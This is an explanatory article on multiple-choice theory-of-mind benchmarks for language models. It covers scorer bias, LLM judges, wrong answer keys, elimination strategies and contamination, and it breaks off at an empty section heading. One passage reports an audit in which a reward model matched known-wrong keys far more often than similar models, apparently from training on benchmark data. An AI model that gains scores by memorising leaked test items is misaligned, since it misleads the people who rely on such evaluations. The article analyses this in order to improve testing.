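# Multiple-choice tests of social cognition in language models: scorer bias, answer-format effects and leaked test items

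## What these tests ask and how answers are scored

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions and knowledge to oneself and to others. Psychologists have studied it since the late 1970s, largely in children, and have written many short stories with questions that test it. Since about 2022, computer scientists have given such stories to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Many of the resulting tests are multiple-choice, which makes them cheap to run but also introduces some problems that have little to do with theory of mind.

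In the best-known story, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne hides the marble in her own box. The question is where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

Sally will look in her basket, because she left the marble there and nobody has told her that Anne moved it to the box. The test depends on this mismatch between Sally's belief and the marble's actual location. If Anne had left the marble alone, a respondent who ignored Sally and tracked only the marble would also answer "the basket" and pass. Once Anne has moved it, the respondent has to keep track of both the marble's location and Sally's belief, and answer from her belief. Psychologists call this a false-belief task. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the design in 1983, and the Sally and Anne version followed in 1985. In a harder variant, called second-order, the question is about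 a belief about a belief, such as where Anne thinks Sally will look.

Four other tasks appear often in work on language models. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes newly written versions of all four, and its examples show what the tasks involve.

- **Unexpected contents.** A cabinet with the label "carrot" turns out to hold a coat. Someone who has seen only the label will expect carrots.
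- **Hinting.** A character makes an indirect remark, and the respondent has to work out what the speaker wants.
- **Faux pas.** A character says something awkward or hurtful without meaning to. The respondent has to notice it, and often also has to work out what the speaker did not know.
- **Strange Stories.** People say things that are not literally true (lies, white lies, jokes, sarcasm), and the respondent explains why. A mother serves her daughter's favourite dish, the girl does not look up from the television, and the mother says: "You are really polite!"

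### From a story to an item

In one ToMBench hinting story, Wang Hong makes dinner. Her partner, Cao Sheng, takes a bite and asks whether it has been a long time since they bought salt. The question is what Cao Sheng really wants to say.

Put that way, the question calls for an open-ended answer, one that the respondent writes without seeing any options. "The food needs salt" is plainly right. "He doesn't like her cooking" is perhaps half right, and two graders could easily differ over "he wants her to pass the salt". Somebody has to judge, and graders, human or machine, make errors of their own. The multiple-choice version avoids the judgement by adding four options (in paraphrase):

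- A. He is asking whether the salt has run out.
- B. He is saying that he needs more salt than before.
- C. He is hinting that the dinner is short of salt.
- D. He is reminding her to buy more ingredients.

The story, question and options together make one item. Option C is the key, the option that counts as correct, and the other three are distractors. Option A is a good distractor because a respondent who misses hints would choose its literal reading. An item bank is a fixed collection of items, often with several items based on the same story.

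Accuracy is the share of items on which the respondent's choice matches the key. Interpreting it requires knowing the chance level, which is the average score from blind guessing. For an item with k options, the chance level is 1/k, and for a whole bank it is the average of 1/k over the items. If a share p of the items have two options and the rest have four, the chance level is p/2 + (1 − p)/4.

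ToMBench mixes yes/no items with four-option ones, so the score expected from guessing can differ between tasks. In Chen and colleagues' example of the faux pas task, a girl who has just won a composition competition tells a classmate that his entry was "not bad" and adds an expression of regret. The model then has to answer whether anyone said something inappropriate, which sentence it was, who won, and whether the girl knew how much the classmate wanted to win. The first and last questions have two options and the middle two have four. The task has 560 items on 140 stories, or four per story. If every story follows this pattern, guessing would score 37.5% on average, compared with 25% on a task with only four-option items. A score of 60% would then be 22.5 points above chance on the faux pas task and 35 points above chance on the four-option task. Chen and colleagues attribute the models'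 fairly high faux pas scores partly to the true/false items.

Scores can also fall below chance. Random guessing would still land on the correct answer some of the time, so a model that scores far below chance must tend to choose a particular wrong option. In one set of ToMBench items, a character imitates something, and the respondent has to see that nobody can imitate what they have never heard of. In one item, a robot on a space station without plants sways and bends to the ground, and the options for what it is imitating include a sunflower. Human respondents scored 93.3% on this set, while one version of GPT-4 scored 3.3% on the English items.

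### What a model may have read before the test

A model's score on any of these items also depends on its training, which happens in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection, much of it from the web. That collection may well include a psychology paper that prints the Sally and Anne story in full. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on sample requests with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Chen and colleagues name all three as stages where models may have been exposed to the older psychological tests.

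Developers now often add a stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Multiple-choice items suit this stage well because the key can supply the reward without anyone reading the answer. Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Social-R1*, openly used theory-of-mind items this way. They wrote 800 new items, trained two small models on 700 and kept 100 for testing, and they rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the right choice. This is fine as long as everybody knows which items were used for training and which for testing. It becomes a problem when test items, or close copies, are in the training data and nobody can say so for certain, which researchers call contamination.

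### ToMBench

Chen and colleagues designed ToMBench with both grading and contamination in mind. They began with eight established psychology tasks. These include false belief, hinting, faux pas and Strange Stories, as well as a task on persuasion and one on what a speaker implies by saying "some" when they could have said "all". They then used ATOMS (Abilities in Theory of Mind Space), a framework that psychologists drew up from tests for young children. It lists 39 abilities under seven headings. Chen and colleagues dropped perception, which requires pictures, and some mixed abilities, which left 31. The eight tasks cover only 19 of these, so the researchers wrote extra items for the other 12. ToMBench has 2,860 items in total, each in Chinese and English.

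They took nothing from existing tests. After psychologists trained them, they wrote the stories themselves, using ideas from posts on Reddit, Twitter, Zhihu and Weibo, such as a thread in which people described hints they had picked up from others. They wrote in Chinese, had GPT-4 translate the text into English, and checked the translation by hand. They left the answer keys out of the text they sent to GPT-4.

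Validation took two rounds. First, one author answered all the items another had written, and the two discussed any disagreements and changed items where necessary. A third author then joined them to discuss the remaining disagreements. Final agreement was 99.4%.

That figure counts agreement after colleagues had discussed the disputed items and rewritten some of them, so it does not measure how often two readers would pick the same option on their own. A better guide is the score of 20 graduate students, all native speakers of Chinese, who together answered the Chinese version without examples or coaching. They averaged 85.4% over the eight tasks, with 97.1% on hinting but only 70% on persuasion. In the printed persuasion example, a six-year-old wants to go to an amusement park that her father finds too noisy, and the options include looking up what parks do about noise and proposing to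 go at a quieter hour. Some of the students' misses must be ordinary mistakes, but on items like this one, some may be defensible answers that the key does not allow.

The best of the ten models in the 2024 study, a version of GPT-4, scored 75.3%, about ten points below the students, though it beat them on the false-belief stories. Chen and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that counts a story as correct only if the respondent gets all its items right. Under this rule, the students' score fell by 13.6 points and every model's fell by at least 20, so the gap between the students and the best model widened to 16.2 points.

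### Scores since 2024

Those results are now out of date. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran nine later models on ToMBench. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 81.8%, less than four points below the students. The smaller o4-mini scored 80.3%, DeepSeek-R1 80.1% and GPT-4o 79.7%. In every model family they compared, models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering did better on ToMBench than those that do not. On ToMATO, another multiple-choice bank, which uses conversations, the models without this reasoning did better in every family.

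All of those models date from 2024 and 2025. The evidence for 2026 models is thinner and harder to interpret. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested two lightweight ones on a subset of 730 English ToMBench items, where GPT-5.6-Luna scored 73.8% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 70.0%. Those scores look worse than GPT-4's in 2024. But the same table lists GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, released in November 2023, at 75.1%, and that model scored under 60% in the 2024 paper. If the provider still serves the same model, the extra 15 points come from the choice of items or from differences in prompting and scoring. The subset scores therefore can't be compared with full-bank scores. They can be used to compare models with one another, though it is odd that GPT-3.5 scores higher than both newer models.

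Newer, harder question banks leave models much more room for improvement. Wu and colleagues designed the 800 items of ToMBench-Hard to defeat superficial strategies such as matching words between question and options. o3's score drops to 59% on these items, while human experts score just under 90%. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), a study of higher-order theory of mind with 1,800 questions, includes two of 2026's larger models. GPT-6 Sol reached 59.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 59.1% when asked to reason step by step without their extended thinking mode. They reached 71.2% and 70.4% under a different procedure, HOPTRACE, so these scores depend on the prompting method as well as the model.

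The largest recent bank, *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), contains 8,513 items in Chinese and English, covering 46 tasks ("paradigms" in the paper). Every item has four options, so chance is 25%. For 44 of the tasks, the team wrote a few examples and GPT-5.1 generated most of the items. Two students from a pool of 42 graduate students then answered each item independently, and another expert revised or discarded items on which the students disagreed with each other or with GPT-5.1. The students' agreement rates are from before any discussion, unlike the ToMBench figure. They are above 95% on many tasks, but only 71% on one about the mistakes people make when they know an object through a single sense.

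Tong and colleagues tested 22 models, the oldest from July 2023. The early Llama-2 models scored between 45% and 55%, and by late 2025 GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max had passed 80%. GPT-5.1 was used to help write the test, which is a reason to treat its score with caution, but this concern does not apply to Qwen3-Max. Chung and colleagues report 81.5% for GPT-5.6-Luna and 77.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a subset of 2,154 CogToM items.

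The overall averages hide large differences between abilities. On emotion, desire and non-literal speech, most results lie between 80% and 95%. On perception, where the respondent has to work out what a scene looks like from someone else's position, the median is about 20%, which is below chance, although the human annotators hardly disagreed. GPT-5.1 scores 96% on stories about hidden emotions but 62% on a task about whether a person who has or has not looked at something knows about it, which small children usually master first. Tong and colleagues also separated the task types that earlier banks already covered from those they added. Average accuracy on the older types is mostly between 90% and 100%, so those items no longer distinguish well between good models. Accuracy alone cannot show whether models with high scores on these items have learned to reason about minds or have seen many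 similar stories.

Chen and colleagues said that ToMBench's multiple-choice format would allow "automated and unbiased evaluation" and that writing its inventory from scratch would "strictly avoid data leakage". Earlier tests had weaknesses on both counts, since experts had to mark most of the psychologists' tests by hand and the material had been in print long before anyone trained a language model. A fixed key removes the grader's judgement from the scoring, but whether the result is unbiased also depends on how a list of four options affects the respondent. The stories were new when ToMBench was written, but the test is now public and other researchers use it freely, so its items can now leak into training data. CogToM's data has also been public since July 2026, when Tong and colleagues released it with the published paper.

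## Scorer bias and what a fixed answer key does to it

Scorer bias is the systematic part of a grader's error. It shifts marks in the same direction whenever an answer has a feature that shouldn't count, such as length or a confident tone. Some of the disagreement between two graders marking written answers to the salt question will instead be random. A tired grader might pass "he wants her to pass the salt" in the morning and fail the same words in the afternoon, and nobody could predict which respondents would benefit.

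Random error does less harm. If a grader gets each verdict wrong with probability e, whatever the answer looks like, then a respondent who is right a share p of the time receives an average score of

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If a grader misjudges answers at random with probability e = 0.1, a model that deserves 90% gets 82%, and one that deserves 60% gets 58%. Scores move towards 50% but keep their order, which will show with enough answers. Bias can reverse the order. Suppose model X is right 60% of the time and writes its wrong answers so fluently that the grader passes a quarter of them. It scores 70%. Model Y is right 65% of the time, but its wrong answers are blunt and the grader passes only one in twenty, so it scores just under 67%. Collecting more answers would not help, and neither would adding a second grader who also favours fluency. The two graders would agree very well, so a high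 agreement rate is good evidence against random error but poor evidence against bias.

Scoring answers to questions about social stories leaves a lot of room for bias. "Where is the marble?" is easy to mark, but "Why did she say that?" can be answered correctly in many different wordings, and marking instructions sometimes just ask raters to use their expertise and intuition. A lenient grader who knows the intended answer can read it into three vague words, and a polished paragraph can earn credit for an inference it doesn't quite make. Graders who know who answered may also forgive a gap in a child's answer but penalize the same gap in a chatbot's. Hiding the respondent's identity only partly helps, because chatbots and six-year-olds write differently and graders may still be able to tell them apart.

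Automated marking does not necessarily remove scorer bias. *Measuring Children’s Mindreading Ability with Machine Comprehension* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes scoring models trained on children's answers that people had marked by hand. Such a model can be perfectly consistent and still reproduce the leniency of the people who marked its training examples.

### Language models as graders

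Most researchers who collect open-ended answers from language models now have another language model, called an LLM judge, grade them. These judges are known to prefer longer answers and text in their own style. When they compare two answers side by side, they also tend to prefer whichever comes first (or second). A judge that marks one answer at a time against a reference avoids this position bias, but length and style can still affect the grade.

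Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, give an example of bias toward longer answers. In a task to describe business etiquette in Japan, the approved answer includes the claim that women should take the lead in business meetings, while the rejected answer sensibly covers hierarchy, formal titles and punctuality. Land and Bikel label the case a "judge verbosity artifact". They also cite earlier work in which both human and machine raters gave too little weight to facts and too much to surface features.

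For theory of mind, the most useful figures come from *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different group from the one behind ToMBench. CoMMET has 591 illustrated stories with 1,976 open-ended questions, which the respondent answers as the story unfolds. In one story, Leo asks his mother for a red race car, then changes his mind and shouts that he wants the blue robot. The shop is noisy and she doesn't hear him. The race cars have sold out, so she buys the robot instead and apologises that the shop didn't have the toy he asked for. The respondent is asked why Leo is surprised when he opens the bag and finds the robot.

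The expected answer is that Leo thought his mother had heard him, so he took her to mean that the robots had sold out. Models often answer, wrongly, that Leo believed his mother did not know he had changed his mind. The answer "because she never heard him ask for the robot" is true and part of the explanation, but it leaves open whether Leo knows she didn't hear him. To be marked correct, an answer must not make the false inference about what Leo knows and must say that he did not expect the robot. A strict grader would fail the "never heard him" answer for omitting the second point, while a lenient one would probably fill it in.

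Chen, Jiang and colleagues had three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, mark the same 2,582 answers by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Any two judges gave the same mark to about 97% of the answers. Two human experts then reviewed 89 answers to "why" questions on which the judges had split. Random marking would have matched the experts about half the time, but they agreed with Gemini on 82% of these answers, with GPT-5.4 on 55% and with Claude Opus on 29%.

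A majority vote among the three judges would not have solved the problem. On each disputed answer, one judge disagreed with the other two, so the experts agreed with either two judges or one. Across the 89 answers, the judges matched the experts 148 times in total, so the experts sided with the majority on 59 answers, or 66%. Gemini alone matched the experts more often. On a second set of 53 disputed answers, which GPT-4o gave to questions that depend on pictures, Gemini matched the experts on 74%, GPT-5.4 on 55% and Claude Opus on 45%, and a majority vote would have tied with Gemini.

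Claude Opus came last with both sets of answers, so the first result is probably not just due to a Claude judge grading a Claude model. But an agreement rate doesn't record the direction of disagreements, so we can't tell from these figures whether any of the judges was too strict or too lenient.

The CoMMET team chose Gemini 3.1 Pro as their judge, which was reasonable on this evidence. But the experts looked only at disputed answers. The three judges agreed on roughly 2,470 of the 2,582 answers. If all three were wrong on 2% of those, the experts would have missed about 50 errors, compared with the 16 they found in Gemini's verdicts on the disputed "why" answers. The judge might also favour Gemini models, because an earlier Gemini model drafted the stories and the expected answers before people corrected them. Any favouritism was not strong enough to put a Gemini model first on the stories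 that need no pictures, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the models the team tested.

Small judging errors have a larger effect here because CoMMET counts a story as correct only if every answer in it is correct. If a judge wrongly failed 3% of good answers, independently of one another, a respondent who answered all five questions in Leo's story well would fail the story about 14% of the time.

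Eight adult volunteers also took a portion of the test. They got 76% of the stories right without pictures, a lower score than several of the models. Some lost marks through carelessness and others for being too brief. One said that the character wanted to show his drawing, but not that the drawing was in the yellow folder. Perhaps that person had missed the connection, but people also leave out what seems obvious, which chatbots rarely do. A scoring rule that requires every step will tend to favour respondents who write more.

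### Three scorers, two rankings

Another approach is to let the respondent write freely and then have a program find the multiple-choice option closest to the answer. Liu, Pretty and colleagues (2025), in *TactfulToM*, did this in a test about white lies, built on 100 conversations. One type of question asks why a character told the lie, and the key names the kind motive behind it. They matched the free answers to options in three ways:

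- **Text similarity.** A small model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program picks the option whose list points in the most similar direction (cosine similarity).
- **Word overlap.** The program counts the words that the answer and the option share, doubles that number, and divides by the total number of words in both (token F1).
- **LLM judge.** DeepSeek-V3 decides which option is closest.

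The table gives the percentage of free answers that each method matched to the key.

| Model | Text similarity | Word overlap | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.8 | 35.7 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o | 22.6 | 27.4 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.2 | 10.7 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.0 | 9.5 | 25.0 |

GPT-4o ranks second by the first two methods and last by the third. It scores nearly three times as high as Qwen under word overlap but a third lower than Qwen under the judge. The percentages are consistent with 84 answers per model, so the judge's top three are only two answers apart and their order means little. GPT-4o's drop is harder to explain by chance, because all three methods scored the same answers. DeepSeek-V3 was both a judge and one of the models scored, but its lead is smallest in the column it judged.

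Scoring free answers by word overlap can mark a good answer wrong. In an older white-lie story, Helen wants a rabbit, gets encyclopedias, and tells her parents they are just what she wanted. Suppose the key is "She didn't want to hurt her parents' feelings", a distractor is "She wanted the encyclopedias, not a rabbit", and a respondent writes, "She wanted a rabbit but hid it to be kind." The answer shares two words with the key, for an overlap of 4/18, or 0.22, and four with the distractor, for 8/17, or 0.47, so the program marks it wrong. Liu and colleagues deliberately wrote distractors with strong word associations to catch models that match words instead of reasoning. Word-overlap scoring reintroduces the same weakness in the scorer.

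All three methods also force every answer onto the nearest option, even an answer that resembles none of them.

### The argument for a fixed key

Chen and colleagues argued for multiple choice in ToMBench on the grounds that graders are inconsistent and sometimes biased, whereas a fixed key needs no grader, so scoring with one is unbiased. They also argued that expert marking costs too much at this scale.

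The first premise is well supported. The second is true of the marking itself, since a few lines of code can compare one letter with another. Together they show that the scoring is consistent. The same choice earns the same mark, no matter who made it or how well they would have explained it. This removes any bias that comes from reading answers, including a preference for long or fluent ones. But somebody still had to decide, before anyone answered, that one option was right and the other three were wrong, which is the kind of judgement a grader makes.

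An error in the answer key lowers the score of every model that picks the right option, for as long as the test is used, whereas an undecided grader may rule differently from one model to the next. Running the test again repeats the error, so it looks like a reliable finding. If 5% of the keyed answers are wrong, a respondent who always picks the right option scores 95%, and the only way to score higher is to make the same mistakes as the person who wrote the key.

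When two options are both defensible, respondents score higher if they happen to share the taste of the person who wrote the key. In one ToMBench item, Xinxin has a stomach ache but hides it so that her mother will let her go to a party. Respondents must choose her real feeling from sad, scared, happy and disappointed. The keyed answer is "sad", but "scared" seems at least as good, because her mother might find out, and "disappointed" is also plausible.

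### Persuading a father

The persuasion item about the amusement park shows how much a key can take for granted. Xiao Hong, the six-year-old, badly wants to go today, which is a Saturday, and her father objects to the noise. The options for persuading him are (in paraphrase):

- A. She looks up information to prove that parks now limit noise, with soundproof walls for example.
- B. She tells him that she has not been for a long time and that it is a very special wish.
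- C. She suggests going somewhere else, such as a zoo, if he really does not want to go.
- D. She suggests going in the early morning or on a weekday, when it is quieter.

CogToM contains a nearly identical item. Tong and colleagues give A as the key because Xiao Hong has to convince her father that the noise is not that serious. This is a fair reason to reject B, which ignores his objection, and C, which gives up on the amusement park. It is a weak reason to reject D, since going at a quiet time also answers the objection, arguably better, because her father does not have to admit he was wrong.

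The best case against D is that Xiao Hong wants to go today and a weekday visit would mean waiting. Tong and colleagues don't make that argument, though their explanation gives the day as Sunday. Their version of D keeps the weekdays but leaves out the early morning, which makes A somewhat easier to defend. But A requires a six-year-old to research noise control, and nothing in the story suggests that the local park has any.

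Even the question can be read in more than one way. ToMBench's English version asks how Xiao Hong persuades her father, and CogToM's asks how she should. Anyone who reads ToMBench's wording as asking for a prediction about a small child could reasonably pick B. ToMBench also uses the item to test understanding of how desires affect actions and emotions, while CogToM uses it to test understanding that people want different things.

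ToMBench reports 95% agreement after discussion on its 100 persuasion items, but the students scored 70% on them. Carelessness cannot explain much of that gap, because the same students did very well on hinting. The distribution of wrong answers would help show whether some items have a second defensible answer. If an item does, most of its misses should fall on that answer, whereas careless errors should be spread across the distractors.

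CogToM's figures look much better, since the two annotators for each persuasion item always agreed. But their agreement partly measures how well they had learned a rule. Their training material included example items, such as the amusement park one, with the keys and the reasons for them, and they had learned from it that persuading someone means rebutting the objection. They were still a useful check on GPT-5.1, which had drafted the keys. Both annotators rejected its answer on 17% of the persuasion items, and the final reviewer also found a defect in 17%.

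A model that scored 80% on ToMBench's persuasion items would match the answer key more often than the students do, but that score would not show whether the model is better than they are at persuading people.

### Finding wrong keys from the pattern of answers

Reviewers can use models' results to find items that may have wrong keys, instead of rereading thousands of items. Stronger models match the key more often than weaker ones when the key is correct. If the key is wrong, stronger models tend to choose the right answer and lose the mark, so they match the key less often than weaker ones.

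Land and Bikel used this idea to audit 20,986 items from seven existing benchmarks, with answers from 114 models. Their tool was item response theory, a set of statistical methods that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates an ability for each respondent and a curve for each item at the same time. In the version they used, the probability that a model of ability θ matches the key is

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

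where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty b sets where along the ability scale the curve rises, and a sets how steeply. The floor c is how often very weak models match the key, by guessing for instance. The ceiling d is how often an arbitrarily strong model would match it.

They dropped about 1,800 items that gave no usable information, mostly because every model had given the same answer. They then estimated abilities from the 16,300 items that broadly followed the overall ranking of models, so that bad items would not distort the scale. With the abilities fixed, they fitted each item's curve twice. The first fit sets d to 1, so the curve rises towards certainty. The second sets d to 0, which turns the formula into c(1 − σ(a(θ − b))), a curve that falls from c to zero as ability grows. If the falling curve predicts the results better, the item is suspect, and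 the size of the difference determines its place in the review queue.

The method flagged 874 items. By Land and Bikel's reference labels, 81% of those had a wrong key or no clear answer, compared with 3% of the items it did not flag. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those without a clear answer, 95% had a wrong key. A much simpler method, which ranks items by how many of the ten best models disagree with the key, reached 91.5%.

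Those reference labels came from GPT-5.4, which combined the opinions of several strong models. The 95% therefore measures agreement between a method driven by strong models' answers and a verdict from other strong models, and human experts might put it lower. But Land and Bikel also inspected flagged items by hand and found plain errors. Some came from mechanical rules for building the items, and others had passed unnoticed from an older benchmark into newer ones that reused its questions. A third group had no single best answer, and these were mostly near the bottom of the queue.

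The audit also found that Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer, matched the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. These matches raised its score. Land and Bikel suggest that the model had either been trained on the benchmark data or been tuned too closely to the benchmark.

None of the seven benchmarks was about theory of mind, and the method would need care on such tests because it assumes that better models converge on the truth. On ToMBench's imitation items, GPT-4 scored far below chance. If the stronger models in a panel made the same mistake and the weaker ones guessed, the curve would fall and the audit would flag a correct key. The audit could also miss the problem with the amusement park item, because if models at every level of ability split between A and D, the curve would be flat. People still have to reread the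 items, and the ranking is a good way to decide which ones they should reread first.

### More annotators, more keys, partial credit

The obvious remedy is to have several people answer each item and keep only the items on which they agree. This works best if they have not seen the intended answers or the reasons for them. However, the disputed items are often the socially interesting ones, so dropping them all would make the item bank cleaner but also narrower and easier. In CogToM, for example, the annotators gave the same answer on only 66% of the flattery items.

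An answer key can also accept more than one option. In one CoMMET item, the respondent says whether they prefer an apple or chocolate, learns that Sam prefers the other snack, and predicts which one Sam will pick. Both "apple, then chocolate" and "chocolate, then apple" are correct, because the second answer follows from the first. In the amusement park item, somebody would have to make another judgement, that D counts and B does not. Accepting two of the four options would also raise the chance level from 25% to 50%.

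Partial credit avoids a sharp line between right and wrong. Each option could earn credit equal to the share of people who chose it. If 12 out of 20 people picked A, 7 picked D and 1 picked B, the credits would be 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, with nothing for C. Blind guessing would earn 0.25 on average. A model that always chose A, the most popular answer, would earn 0.60, but the people themselves would average only 0.60² + 0.35² + 0.05², or about 0.49. It would be fairer to run the model repeatedly and compare the spread of its choices with the people's.

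## Choosing an answer and producing one

Even when the answer key has no errors, choosing an answer is a different task from producing one. In the salt story, a respondent who sees no options has to think of the possibility that Cao Sheng is complaining about his dinner, while one who sees the four options only has to notice which fits best. The second respondent may not have thought of a complaint until reading option C.

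Memory researchers similarly distinguish recall, where people list what they remember, from recognition, where they pick it out of a set. Cassels and Birch (2014), in *Comparisons of an Open-Ended vs. Forced-Choice ‘Mind Reading’ Task*, point out that recognition tests tend to miss mild memory problems that recall tests detect. They suspected that forced-choice tests about other people's minds also miss mild difficulties that open-ended tests detect.

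Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) formalize the difference between choosing an answer and producing one in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. Let A be the set of all correct answers to a question. A respondent who writes freely has to produce a member of A from everything that could be written. A multiple-choice item supplies one member of A and a few wrong answers, so the respondent only has to tell which one is correct.

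### Reaching the key by elimination

A respondent can also find the correct answer by eliminating the others, without knowing why it is right. Betz, Hoemann and Barrett (2019), in *Words Are a Context for Mental Inference*, describe an experiment in which children saw an unfamiliar face with puffed-out cheeks. The other faces matched familiar words, such as a smile and "happy", which left only the label "pax". The children quickly learned to match "pax" to the puffed-out cheeks, although it doesn't name any emotion.

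Elimination doesn't have to be complete to pay off. Suppose an item has k options, and a respondent rejects each wrong option with probability r, never rejects the key, and guesses among whatever is left. The average score is

(1 − r^k) / (k(1 − r))

With four options, someone who can reject each wrong option half the time, and guesses among the rest, scores 47% on average. Rejecting each one 80% of the time raises the score to 74%. Neither score requires any idea of the answer before reading the options.

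Whether answering by elimination counts as cheating the test depends on what it takes to reject the distractors. In the salt item, a respondent could reject the option about buying more ingredients just because the story mentions only salt. Rejecting the literal reading, that he is asking whether the salt has run out, requires some understanding of hints. Eliminating good distractors can therefore require a fair amount of social reasoning, though still less than answering without options.

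Chandak and colleagues found that language models write longer answers when they are given answer options. The models usually try to solve the question first, and if their answer is not listed, they try again or go through the options one at a time.

### The Eyes Test with and without its words

Much of the human evidence comes from the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, or Eyes Test, whose current adult version dates from 2001. For each of 36 black-and-white photographs of pairs of eyes, the respondent picks which of four words best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. More than 1,500 studies have used the test, according to *The ‘Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test’ may be less robust* (Young, 2025).

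The answer key for the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test began as the researchers' own opinions. In The Transmitter's *It's past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, two critics describe how the researchers took photographs from magazines, chose a word for each and added three distractors. Eight judges then tried each item. An item passed if at least five judges chose the researchers' word and no more than two chose the same distractor. Otherwise, the researchers changed the options and found new judges. They did not ask the judges to describe the eyes in their own words.

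Betz and colleagues recruited 104 adults online. Some took the usual multiple-choice test, while the others saw the same photographs without options and typed one word for each. With options, 71% of the answers matched the answer key. Without options, under 10% of the typed words were the correct word or a synonym, and 41% matched under a much looser standard that required only the same broad tone (positive, negative, neutral or hostile).

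Part of the gap between 71% and 10% comes from how the answers were marked. A thesaurus does not list every reasonable near-synonym, and a person picking from four words never has to come up with one. But typed answers still scored 30 points lower under the looser standard, which is quite generous, since it would count both "worried" and "terrified" as negative.

Betz and colleagues doubt that elimination explains the results for the eyes, because the options change from one photograph to the next. This is a good argument against elimination across items, which does happen when the same words recur. In one experiment they cite, 40% of people called a frowning face "sad" if they had just used that word for another frowning face, compared with 85% if they had called the previous one angry or disgusted. But the argument does not rule out elimination within a single item. In an example from The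 Transmitter, the options are "aghast", "baffled", "distrustful" and "terrified". People who rated this photograph without seeing any words found its mood positive on average, so none of the four fits. Many test-takers still choose "distrustful", the keyed answer, perhaps because it is the least bad option.

Some of the agreement on the keys may therefore come from giving people options to choose from, and even then the agreement is limited. In *A multi-site psychometric evaluation of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, Hafner, Johnson and colleagues (2026) had 640 students rate how well each word described the picture. In a quarter of the items, a distractor got about the same rating as the key.

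Options do not always help, however. Betz and colleagues repeated the comparison with cartoon faces and a list of 16 emotions. For a surprised face, 88% of people typed a matching word, but only 77% picked "surprise" from the list. *Words matter when inferring emotions* (2023) describes a German version in which 64 people typed their answers first and then chose from options. The options raised scores overall, but people labelled a few of the cartoons, such as the excited one, more accurately in their own words. One likely reason is that the typed word "fröhlich" counted as a match for both amusement and happiness, so it could earn credit for two faces, whereas each face had only one correct option.

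### What changes with the format, and what does not

A test can become much harder without changing who does well on it. Lim, Brewer and colleagues (2023), in *Response format changes the reading the mind in the eyes test performance*, looked at this with 70 autistic and 71 non-autistic adults. They used a ten-item version of the Eyes Test and randomly assigned each person to one of the two formats. Three raters marked the typed answers with the help of a dictionary and thesaurus. For the key "skeptical", they accepted "suspicious" and "leery" but not "confused". The average scores out of ten were:

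| | With four options | Typed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic adults | 6.03 | 1.54 |
| Non-autistic adults | 8.45 | 2.75 |

Scores fell by more than two thirds when participants typed their own answers instead of choosing from options, but the non-autistic group scored higher than the autistic group in both formats, even after the researchers controlled for age and verbal IQ. The gap in the typed format suggests that making less use of elimination, an explanation some psychologists had proposed, is not the only reason autistic people score lower on the Eyes Test.

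The gap was larger with answer options than with typed answers, at 2.4 points compared with 1.2. This difference was just significant (p = 0.04) before controlling for age and verbal IQ, but not after (p = 0.09). The two p-values are too close together to settle whether the format changes the size of the gap. Typed scores were also so close to zero that there was little room for a large gap.

Lim and colleagues recommend the multiple-choice version, partly because it is far easier to mark. Its scores also correlated more strongly with scores on a separate test based on videos of social situations (0.59, compared with 0.28 for typed answers). But the video test is also multiple-choice, so people who are good at choosing between given options may do well on both.

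The results for children favour open-ended answers, though less clearly than Cassels and Birch suggest. They gave a children's version of the Eyes Test to 118 children aged four to eight. Those who chose from options scored 49%, and those who answered freely scored 29%, even though the marking required only the right broad tone. Free-answer scores correlated with the children's empathy on a questionnaire (0.29), while multiple-choice scores hardly did (0.09). Cassels and Birch report a significant difference between the two correlations only after correcting for unreliable measurement, which raises them to 0.61 and 0.15. Without the correction, the difference is only about one standard error, which is weak evidence that the correlations differ.

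Their second study included 85 typically developing children and 54 with learning disorders and social difficulties. Every child answered half of the photographs in their own words, then the other half by choosing from options. Among the typically developing children, scores in the two formats were unrelated (a correlation of −0.10). This is surprising for two halves of the same test, but some of it could be noise because each half had only 14 photographs. The children with learning disorders did as well as the others with options but clearly worse without them. They were also about three years older on average than the typically developing children, with roughly the same verbal ability. Since multiple-choice scores rose with verbal ability and free-answer scores did not, the older children's vocabulary may have hidden their difficulty with emotions in the multiple-choice half.

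In this study, the options seem to have demanded more verbal skill than free answers, even though they spared children the effort of finding words. A child had to understand all four words to choose among them, whereas "happy" was good enough for any positive face in the free version. Lim and colleagues' raters required a near-synonym, and in their study verbal IQ correlated about equally with scores in both formats (0.34 with options and 0.29 without). The verbal skill needed for a free answer therefore seems to depend on how strictly raters mark it. This explanation is tentative, because Cassels, in *A systematic analysis of the 'Reading the Mind in the Eyes' task*, tried both marking standards with children and found that the choice of standard had a less clear effect than the format.

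### Language models with and without options

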